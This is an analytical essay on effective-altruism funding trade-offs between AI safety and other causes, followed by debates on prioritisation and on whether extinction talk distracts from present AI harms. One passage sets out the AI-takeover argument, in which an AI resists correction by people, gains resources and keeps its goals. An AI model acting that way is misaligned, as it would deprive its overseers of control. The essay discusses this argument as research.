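Over a longer period, global health's share has probably fallen. The original *Historical EA funding data*, compiled in 2022, recorded $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. The two counts cover different funders, so the difference between 63% and 50% measures the change only roughly.

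### Farm animals

Animal welfare has received a small share of the movement's money since before AI safety funding took off. The 2022 tally projected a share of about 5% for that year, the lowest since 2015. It attributed the low share to GiveWell's successful fundraising and the arrival of money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year. Moore estimates that the share was about 10% in 2025.

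That is still below the roughly 18–24% that survey respondents and leaders in effective altruism said they wanted. The difference has mostly gone to global health, which got about 50%, whereas respondents wanted about 37% for near-term human causes. Catastrophic risks got about 30%, and respondents wanted 35% for longtermist causes. The categories don't match exactly, but on these figures AI safety doesn't explain the gap between preferred and actual funding, because it got less than its supporters asked for.

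Coefficient Giving also gives a larger share of its money to animals than the rest of the movement does, about 10% in 2025 compared with about 5%. Berger and Oehlsen explained in 2023 that few other donors support farm animal welfare, so some of the best projects would often go unfunded without Coefficient Giving. This gave it a reason to protect that budget when it cut GiveWell's. It also means that farm animal groups would have few alternatives if Coefficient Giving moved their money to AI. For now that risk looks small, since Coefficient Giving is significantly increasing its giving to farm animals this year.

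### Smaller groups that study other catastrophes

A reader of Rubens's analysis doubted that funding for other catastrophic risks was holding up, because several well-known organisations had shrunk or closed. These organisations shrank or closed for different reasons.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, a severe pandemic or a collapse of infrastructure. In 2025 it asked for $800,000 to avoid cutting half its programmes. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger mentioned that funding priorities were shifting towards AI safety and argued that resilient food was still a cost-effective way to protect the future. Among the listed organisations, this is the strongest evidence that AI safety has drawn money from other causes, because a co-founder mentioned AI safety in the appeal itself. The evidence would be stronger if a donor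 had confirmed moving money from ALLFED to AI. The $800,000 is about 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025, so a small change in a donor's priorities can decide whether a group like ALLFED keeps its staff.

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded, closed in April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed a long administrative conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute itself worked on AI safety, so its closure isn't evidence that AI safety took money from other causes.

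The other two organisations on the reader's list were the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research group. The reader said both had shrunk but gave no reason. University budgets, the end of a large grant or a change in donor priorities could each explain the decline, so neither case is evidence for or against crowding out.

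Rubens replied that Coefficient Giving was spending more on AI and about as much on other long-term risks as over the previous five years. This can be true even if ALLFED and similar groups lost money. The figures left out other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives most of its money to AI. Of Coefficient Giving's grants for long-term risks, the main graphs included only those for AI and biosecurity. Biosecurity has grown quickly, so a combined total could hide losses in food resilience or the general study of catastrophes.

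Nuclear philanthropy fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021. AI safety is unlikely to have caused much of that fall, because it was receiving only tens of millions of dollars a year at the time.

### Careers and attention

A person can usually do only one full-time job, so AI safety may take people from other causes more easily than it takes grants. In March 2025, the career advice group 80,000 Hours said it would focus on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It thought such AI might arrive by 2030. It kept its existing articles on other problems online, but most of its new work would be about AI.

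Critics objected that a central organisation shouldn't commit to one cause when nobody is certain enough which is best. They also worried about newcomers, many of whom find 80,000 Hours because they want to do good in general and haven't yet chosen a cause. In 80,000 Hours' defence, a small staff can't advise equally well on everything, and if powerful AI really is a few years away, advice on how to prepare for it will soon lose its value. People interested in other causes can still turn to Probably Good, which covers many of them, or Animal Advocacy Careers. The objection about newcomers is harder to answer, because people who have never heard of those organisations won't look for them.

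Rethink Priorities added an AI strategy team and a programme on AI cognition but continued its research on global health and animals. In *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, Davis and colleagues (2025) said the organisation could use about $1.8 million more for global health and $2.2 million more for animal welfare through 2026, compared with $525,000 for AI strategy. They also called it "one of the last organizations focused on cross-cause impact", which suggests that other organisations besides 80,000 Hours had narrowed their focus.

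In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 42% of respondents who worked directly on a cause named AI risks, 19% global health, 18% animal welfare and 14% biosecurity. Respondents could name more than one cause. They rated AI and global health about equally, so their work is more concentrated on AI than their opinions are. But most people who work in global health have never identified with effective altruism, so the survey doesn't cover them. It also doesn't show how many of those working on AI would otherwise have worked on another cause. Moving to AI safety takes nothing from malaria research if the person was an engineer at a software company, but it might if they were an epidemiologist.

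Some fundraisers for animal charities complain that AI now dominates the movement's conferences. They may be right about the programmes, but members are still interested in animal welfare, and their average rating of it in the survey has risen since 2022.

### When AI wealth pays for other causes

The strongest evidence against a lasting loss of funding for other causes is Coefficient Giving's later support for GiveWell. When Coefficient Giving announced its three-year commitment in 2023, GiveWell did not expect any support after 2025. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving promised it $175 million for 2026, and in July 2026 raised that to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving also announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, shared with GiveWell. Its own $212 million share is larger than its biggest AI safety grant.

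The main reason for the increase is that Coefficient Giving expects Good Ventures and other donors to have much more to give in the coming years (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). If they do, the best programmes will be easier to fund later, so it makes sense to spend more now, while money is scarcer.

Belief in rapid AI progress was a secondary reason for bringing spending forward. If people manage it safely, AI that transforms the economy could make the world so rich that global health needs far less charity. Someone who expects this soon should spend a fixed health budget faster. In this case, taking AI seriously helped malaria charities in 2026 by moving spending earlier, without increasing the total.

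Much of the expected new money would come from AI companies. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the donors gave away 10% of that each year, 3% of their annual giving would exceed Coefficient Giving's total 2026 allocation to GiveWell. Moore notes that some of the likely donors have supported GiveWell for years, and that others plan to give to animal welfare and biosecurity as well as AI safety.

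None of this is guaranteed. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) gives about equal odds to global health receiving much more than expected and to it receiving little or nothing. It also calls the current increase a one-off surge, so GiveWell's allocation could fall again in 2027 even if Coefficient Giving's view of AI stays the same.

More money has not ended the competition between causes either. Nearly every fund at Coefficient Giving has a larger budget in 2026, but the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) admits that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions". Some people now make the opposite complaint. Dalva called the $1 billion for GiveWell a mistake, arguing that the money would do more good over ten years in areas such as AI and biosecurity. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Moskovitz had confirmed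 higher budgets "across all categories".

Wealth from AI companies is also separate from the priority given to AI safety. Even if no philanthropist had ever funded AI safety, shares in AI companies would make people rich, and some of them would give to malaria charities. New donors may more than replace the funding global health lost after 2023, but the earlier grants to AI safety could still have taken money from global health.

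## Which arguments put other long-term work ahead of AI safety?

Most people who would put other long-term work first accept that AI could be dangerous. They argue that new money does more good elsewhere, that AI will change the world slowly enough for society to adapt, or that improving the future matters as much as surviving. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that preventing extinction from any cause may be worth much less than longtermists think. These objections weaken parts of the case for prioritizing AI safety, but none refutes it, and some are reasons to fund other work on AI rather than work on other dangers.

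### The case for AI first

The usual case combines five premises:

1. Probability: there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently take control away from people.
2. Timing: this could happen within decades or even years, so the work can't wait.
3. Severity: humanity would not recover and would lose its whole future.
4. Tractability: more research and better policy can reduce the danger.
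5. Neglectedness: few people and little money go to the problem, so each addition makes a large difference.

If these premises are true, and no other cause does as well on all of them together, the next dollar or researcher should go to AI safety. Scale, tractability and neglectedness multiply, so a serious weakness in one premise alone can put another cause first.

The main argument for the probability premise concerns AI systems that pursue goals of their own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in five steps. First, it is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do. Second, whatever its final goal, an AI will probably find it useful to keep running, gain resources and keep that goal unchanged. Third, an AI that can improve itself may quickly become far more capable than people. Fourth, when people notice that it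 isn't doing what they intended and try to correct it, it will resist. Fifth, by then it will be too capable for them to regain control.

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung adds the premise that if such a system can be built, someone will build it, because the incentives are strong and rivals find it hard to coordinate.

Small differences of opinion about each step lead to very different overall probabilities. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 33% overall, while someone who gives each step 50% gets 3%. Published estimates vary even more. The philosopher Émile Torres cites Ord's 1 in 10 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's figure of over 95%, while the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%.

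### Is AI safety still neglected?

Neglectedness is the premise that has changed most. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is likely to grow from about $566 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026. If returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier example of risks A and B, an extra dollar in 2026 would do less than a third as much good as one in 2025. The real drop may be smaller, because philanthropy is only part of total spending on AI safety.

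Whether another cause now looks better than AI safety depends on how fast its budget has grown. At Coefficient Giving, biosecurity grants are on pace to rise about 3.5-fold this year and AI grants about threefold, so biosecurity looks no better relative to AI than it did before. Philanthropic funding for nuclear risk, however, was falling when last counted, and new donors have added only small sums. If the total nuclear risk budget is about the same as last year, a dollar spent there has become up to three times as valuable relative to one spent on AI.

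AI safety also attracts skilled people more easily than it used to. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, says some employers pay new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including company shares. Training fellowships bring far more people into AI safety than into most other neglected problems.

Supporters of AI safety can reply that the problem has grown along with the budget. If returns are logarithmic, someone whose estimate of the danger has tripled while the budget tripled should value the next dollar as much as before. Logarithmic returns are also only a guess, and a larger field can run experiments that a small one could not afford.

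The growth in funding is a good reason to reconsider nuclear risk, particularly for donors who already ranked it close to AI safety. It is unlikely to change anyone else's ranking, because a threefold change in neglectedness is small compared with the disagreement about probability. Ord's estimate for AI is 26 times the superforecasters'.

### Could safety work fail or backfire?

Safety research might achieve little because the problem is too hard. It might also speed up AI, as when training models on human ratings helped companies turn language models into popular products. Partial success is also a danger, because a company may release a system that it would have held back if the system had misbehaved more obviously.

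The usual reply is that few problems are hopeless. *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026), which accompanies the Better Futures essays, supports this with a calculation. If doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it, doubling them for a problem ten times less tractable solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Some problems are that difficult, but they usually have some special feature, such as being impossible even in theory or offering no plan of attack. MacAskill also points out that work on AI takeover seemed very intractable ten years ago, when there was little for a donor to fund.

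This reply addresses the worry that safety work might fail, but not the worry that it might do harm, because its calculation assumes that every doubling helps. Donors can reduce the risk of harm by choosing projects with few commercial uses, such as policy research, independent testing or security against theft of models.

Work on other dangers can backfire too. Thorstad notes that technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it, and that leading writers on existential risk therefore advise against developing such technology. The chance of backfiring is a reason to choose projects carefully in every field, but only a weak reason to work on another danger instead of AI.

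### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the premises about probability and timing behind the case for prioritising AI safety. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but its effects to take decades, as those did. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. After Edison's first central power station opened, it took nearly 40 years for electricity's benefits to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff.

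AI use in 2024 fits this pattern. In August, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant someone had already noticed the infection.

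Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a very intelligent AI would inevitably escape control. In their view, the danger comes from an AI's power, meaning its ability to change the world, and people can limit that power with methods engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs.

#### How the forecasts have held up

The forecast of slow economic effects has held up so far. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the writer Derek Thompson's observation that US GDP growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

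AI capabilities have improved much faster. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software.

Narayanan and Kapoor said their main argument would apply however fast AI methods improved, so this progress does not contradict it. The progress may count against another of the essay's predictions, that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They named two areas where they expected trained people to keep up with AI, forecasting political events and persuading others to act against their own interests. METR's tasks are a poor test of either.

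Slow adoption is also much less reassuring about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change. AI companies that use their own models to build better ones don't have to wait either, since they can adopt a new model as soon as it works. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation of AI research to increase gradually, but METR's figures suggest that gradual change can still be very fast.

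#### What resilience would mean for the ranking

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over trying to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. They argue that restrictions can delay access by only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up with the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) supports this, putting the gap at about three months. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and help hospitals, schools and power grid operators find security flaws. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

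Much of this list is ordinary biosecurity and cybersecurity, so someone who accepts the argument has a good reason to move money from AI safety to pandemic prevention. It is less clear that resilience would help against an AI system trying to take over, which is the danger that most worries people who put AI first. Governments also haven't done much of the work. The 2026 follow-up calls the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, although Narayanan's slides summarising the essay describe preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track".

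A reply called *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. A more basic problem with using the essay to rank causes is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome without giving probabilities. Someone could agree that AI will most likely turn out to be a normal technology and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is enough for the argument that AI safety should come first.

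Their strongest answer is that drastic precautions would make things worse if AI is a normal technology, for example by concentrating control of it in a few hands. This is an argument against some policies, such as licensing every powerful model, but it hardly applies to research grants.

### Would a better future matter more than survival?

MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) argues that improving the future is in the "same ballpark" of priority as ensuring humanity's survival, because survivors might still build a world far worse than it could have been.

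MacAskill represents the expected value of the future as S × F. S, or Surviving, is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future nearly worthless. F, or Flourishing, is how good we should expect the future to be if we avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the best feasible future. If S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view, the expected value is 8% of the value of the best feasible future.

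- Removing all risk of catastrophe raises S to 100% and the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 points.
- Making the future as good as possible if we survive raises F to 100% and the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points.

On these numbers, a disappointing future is 36 times as large a problem as not surviving. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. The first four rows below use MacAskill's illustrative numbers, and the last applies the same formula to Yudkowsky's view of AI.

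| Chance of surviving (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Size of the flourishing problem relative to survival |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

MacAskill acknowledges that someone who expects AI to kill everyone should therefore still put safety first. Someone who expects survivors to do a fairly good job might also put it first, because other considerations can easily outweigh a small advantage in scale.

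MacAskill adds that a world saved from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. On average the risk is 20% and F is 10%, as before. But if our work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we are in the badly run world, and the expected F drops to 1.9%. Saving the world is then worth about a fifth of what it seemed. This argument assumes that badly run worlds are also more dangerous, which MacAskill thinks is likely but debatable.

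#### Can anyone improve the long-run future?

Tractability is the weakest part of the argument, as MacAskill says. He estimates that the flourishing problem is about 100 times as large as the survival problem and 10 to 100 times as neglected. Multiplied together, those figures favour work on flourishing by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Anyone who concludes that the two are only comparable must either think flourishing is far less tractable or distrust such large numbers.

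There are good reasons to think this work is less tractable than preventing extinction. A single foundation can pay for protective equipment or research on controlling AI, but fair rules for settling space or for the rights of AI systems would need laws and probably treaties. Some people would oppose those rules out of self-interest. Any gains could also be lost, because later generations can undo a good law or abandon good values, whereas extinction is permanent. And this work may take years to produce results, by which time superintelligent AI might already exist.

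Preventing extinction also has more allies than work on values. A participant in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) argued that this makes work on extinction more tractable but leaves work on values more neglected. MacAskill agreed with that framing. Which effect is larger is unclear.

The choice may also make little practical difference. jackva argues in *jackva's quick takes* that few projects predictably help with only one of the two goals. For example, MacAskill's suggestions for improving the future include giving advanced AI good values and stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, work that many people would call AI safety.

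#### MacAskill's longer list of causes

MacAskill's October 2025 essay turns this into advice for effective altruists. MacAskill wants them to keep working on global health, farm animals, AI safety and pandemics, but to add other problems that powerful AI would create. These include the following:

- AI-assisted coups
- the welfare and rights of AI systems
- AI that manipulates people or damages public debate
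- the gradual loss of human influence
- the governance of space

MacAskill suggests that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on causes outside its traditional list for now, rising to 30% or more later. He thinks people who enter these areas will generally do more good than additional AI safety researchers. In a later interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he calls the personality and dispositions of AI models one of the most important and neglected influences on the future.

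MacAskill's main caution is that these fields have few organisations to join or fund, much like AI safety around 2014. Even a very neglected field can't use a large grant well if it has nobody to hire, so the essay is a better argument for paying a few people to start new fields than for moving large sums away from AI safety. It also gives little support to the view that effective altruism has become too focused on AI, since most of the additions are about AI too.

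### Thorstad's arithmetic

Many longtermists believe both that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the first belief undermines the second.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, V, is therefore

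V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by 1 − r produces the same series without its first term:

(1 − r)V = V − v(1 − r)

Rearranging gives rV = v(1 − r), and so

V = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. Our chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything afterwards, which add up to v ÷ r. The gain is

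(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = fv

A pessimist has more danger to remove this century but less future to protect, because each later century is just as dangerous. These two effects cancel exactly, so halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing this century's risk entirely adds only v, the value of one century.

That is still a lot of good, but a tiny fraction of what longtermists usually assume. In Greaves and MacAskill's healthcare example, each $100 was expected to yield about 200 million future lives. If a century is instead worth 10 billion lives and the risk is 20% in every century, the same $250 billion, with the same effect on this century's risk, saves about 23,000 lives, or one for every $11 million. The best charities that help people now save a life for about $4,000.

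#### Does the result survive other assumptions?

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. With a risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth a tenth of the present century's value in the simple model. If later centuries grow steadily more valuable, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the same cut is worth half the present century's value. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value, and if it grows with the cube, about 60 times. Without such growth, lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

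Faster growth could overturn the result. A commenter on Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, which covered an earlier version of the argument, suggested that a civilisation spread through space could eventually produce a billion times as much value per century as ours. If humanity reached that level in 20 centuries, the 10% cut would be worth more than a million times the value of the present century, even if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad replied that the paper hadn't considered this pattern of growth.

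Thorstad's argument also gives no reason to rank one extinction risk above another, because the formula is the same whether f comes from work on AI, pathogens or nuclear weapons. Anyone who thinks AI is the largest and most tractable of these risks would still put it first among them. But the argument makes the longtermist case for putting any such work ahead of causes like poverty much weaker.

### What if the danger soon passes?

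The most important reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Many people who think the danger is high now also expect it to fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and agrees that it could restore the astronomical value of preventing extinction.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, s, permanently. Cutting this century's risk by f is now worth

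fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s) ÷ s

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and is never worth more than fv. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future that follows. That value is enormous when s is very small. The table shows how many centuries a 10% cut is worth if the risk is 20% during the dangerous period.

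| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The top figure in the table, 160, is 1,600 times the simple model's 0.1. If the danger is short, a higher estimate of the risk again strengthens the case for reducing it. With two dangerous centuries, the second part of the formula is proportional to r(1 − r), which is 0.09 at a risk of 10% and 0.16 at 20%. But if the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety, so cutting the risk in one century hardly matters.

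#### Why the reply often relies on AI

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short danger and finds them all too weak:

- Humanity may become wiser. But even if every country acted for the whole world, Thorstad estimates that this would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to them, far less than the argument needs.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model shows how this could drive risk towards zero. In that model, however, risk comes from consumption, while most pessimists blame new technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way.
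- People may settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but a superintelligent AI that had taken over Earth would hardly be stopped by a few colonists on Mars.

A fourth reason is that AI itself could end the danger, for example by putting the world under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but doesn't answer it, because it involves too many questions about AI for one paper. It may be the strongest of the four, since it is the only one that gives reason to expect a very large fall in risk within a century or two.

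Carl Shulman gives seven reasons to expect the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Two depend on AI. Well-behaved AI systems could block dangerous ones, and AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The others include cheap detection of pathogens, technology that protects neutral countries from nuclear winter, and settlement of space.

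Shulman also argues that we don't need to be sure lasting safety is achievable. Someone who gives a 50% chance to the best case in the table, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the 10% cut at about 80 centuries. Even a 1% chance makes it worth 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times the simple model's figure. One would have to be almost certain that lasting safety can't be achieved to keep Thorstad's conclusion.

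Thorstad replied to similar objections that risk has to fall quickly and keep falling, and that people should explain what would make it do so. That is a fair demand, but the other side has a burden of proof too, because nobody has shown that risk will stay high. Thorstad's result is most useful as a conditional claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value only if lasting safety is a real possibility or the future becomes valuable very quickly.

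If AI is the most likely route to safety, AI safety is especially important, because success would remove the danger from AI and might also reduce the danger from pathogens and nuclear weapons. Work on pandemics and nuclear war would still matter, since humanity has to survive until AI can provide that safety. But an authority powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also become a permanent dictatorship, so it would matter a great deal who controlled the AI.

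### The case that counts only people now alive

People can think AI safety deserves much more than it gets without accepting longtermism. The American government values preventing one death at around $10 million. MacAskill calculates that, at this value, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States is worth over $1 trillion to Americans alone. Thorstad's arithmetic doesn't affect this argument, and Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risks may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

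It is harder to show on these terms that AI should come ahead of every other cause. The LEAP experts put the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so expected deaths are at least 8 million if progress is slow and 40 million if it is rapid. Suppose that ten years of funding at the 2026 level, a total of $18.5 billion, would remove a tenth of the risk.

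| | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved in expectation | 800,000 | 4 million |
| Cost per life | $23,000 | $4,600 |

The assumption that this money removes a tenth of the risk is a guess. The cost per life could also be up to ten times lower, because a catastrophe might kill everyone rather than a tenth of humanity. On these figures, AI safety is hundreds of times better value than the American government's standard requires. It is close to the best health charities, at about $4,000 per life, if progress is rapid, but much worse if progress is slow and the catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity.

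Counting only people now alive also changes how the dangers rank. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. A longtermist would consider the second far worse because it also destroys the future, while someone who counts only the living would consider it about 1% worse. Nuclear war therefore ranks higher when only the living count, and it ranks above AI if we use the superforecasters' figures, though not the specialists'.

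Giving priority to people alive today counts most against work to improve the distant future. Forethought acknowledges that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival. Among long-term priorities, AI safety then competes mainly with work on nuclear war and pandemics, and the choice between them could depend on when powerful AI arrives. Nearly everyone now alive could be among its victims if it arrives around 2033, but most of them will have died of other causes by 2090.

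## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms of AI?

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people less worried about the harms AI already causes. The evidence on news coverage, laws and grants is weaker, but little of it suggests that talk of extinction has drawn attention or money away from present harms. The main exception is the agenda of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Most of this evidence dates from 2022 to 2024, before American lawmakers became so concerned about companies losing control of their models, so the findings may not hold today.

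### The charge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that the letter ignored what AI companies were already doing, which they said included exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power among a few people. They wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them accountable for what their systems produce.

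In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Swoboda and colleagues summarise the editorial as arguing that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for powerful AI, which helps companies attract investment and avoid regulation, and that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

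In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that company research reports draw regulators' attention towards imaginary scenarios and away from wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, call the problem a "visibility gap". They reviewed 167 papers on the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT and sorted the harms and risks into 14 categories. In their view, the British summit and a parallel G7 process prioritized speculative catastrophes despite this research. The review is good evidence that researchers have documented present harms thoroughly, but they didn't measure how much attention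 governments give those harms.

These critics are making at least three separate claims:

- People worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction.
- Journalists and lawmakers neglect present harms.
- Money and skilled people leave work on present harms for work on catastrophic risks.

Any of these could be true without the others. Lawmakers might spend a year on extinction while voters went on worrying about their jobs.

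Many of the critics also think the danger of extinction is imaginary. Anyone sure of that will consider all attention to it wasted, even if none is drawn away from present harms. Part of the dispute is therefore about how large the risk is, which evidence about distraction can't settle.

### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two premises, that talk of extinction has four effects on investment and public debate, and that these effects distract from the harms AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

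| Claimed effect | Did it happen? | Did talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. The money could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. They are prominent, but so are academics and others | Probably not. Executives in tobacco and energy also had great influence, and usually played risks down | It could, but companies ask for self-regulation anyway |
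| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | Little evidence. They also respond to present harms that hurt their brands | Doubtful. OpenAI allegedly used contracts to stop staff reporting safety risks to regulators | Somewhat, but frightening people also invites regulation |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Mostly not. Recent measures also cover present harms | Doubtful. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle, if rules applied only to future systems |

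Their most convincing point is that investment and fear could have grown together without either causing the other, because ChatGPT made AI look both more profitable and more dangerous.

Some of the paper's other replies rest on single cases. For example, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, but this shows only how one company reacted to an embarrassing failure. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Gebru and colleagues were attacking.

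Swoboda and colleagues concede that real trade-offs can arise. A regulator worried about discrimination might make companies remove biased and abusive text from their training data, while one worried about extinction might think this achieves little. An agency with a small staff would have to choose between these priorities. They conclude that the general claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported. A particular agency or summit could still have been distracted.

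### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws individuals' attention away from AI's present harms. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Nobody took part twice. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

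Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either existential risks, present harms or benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

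The table shows how people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
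| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
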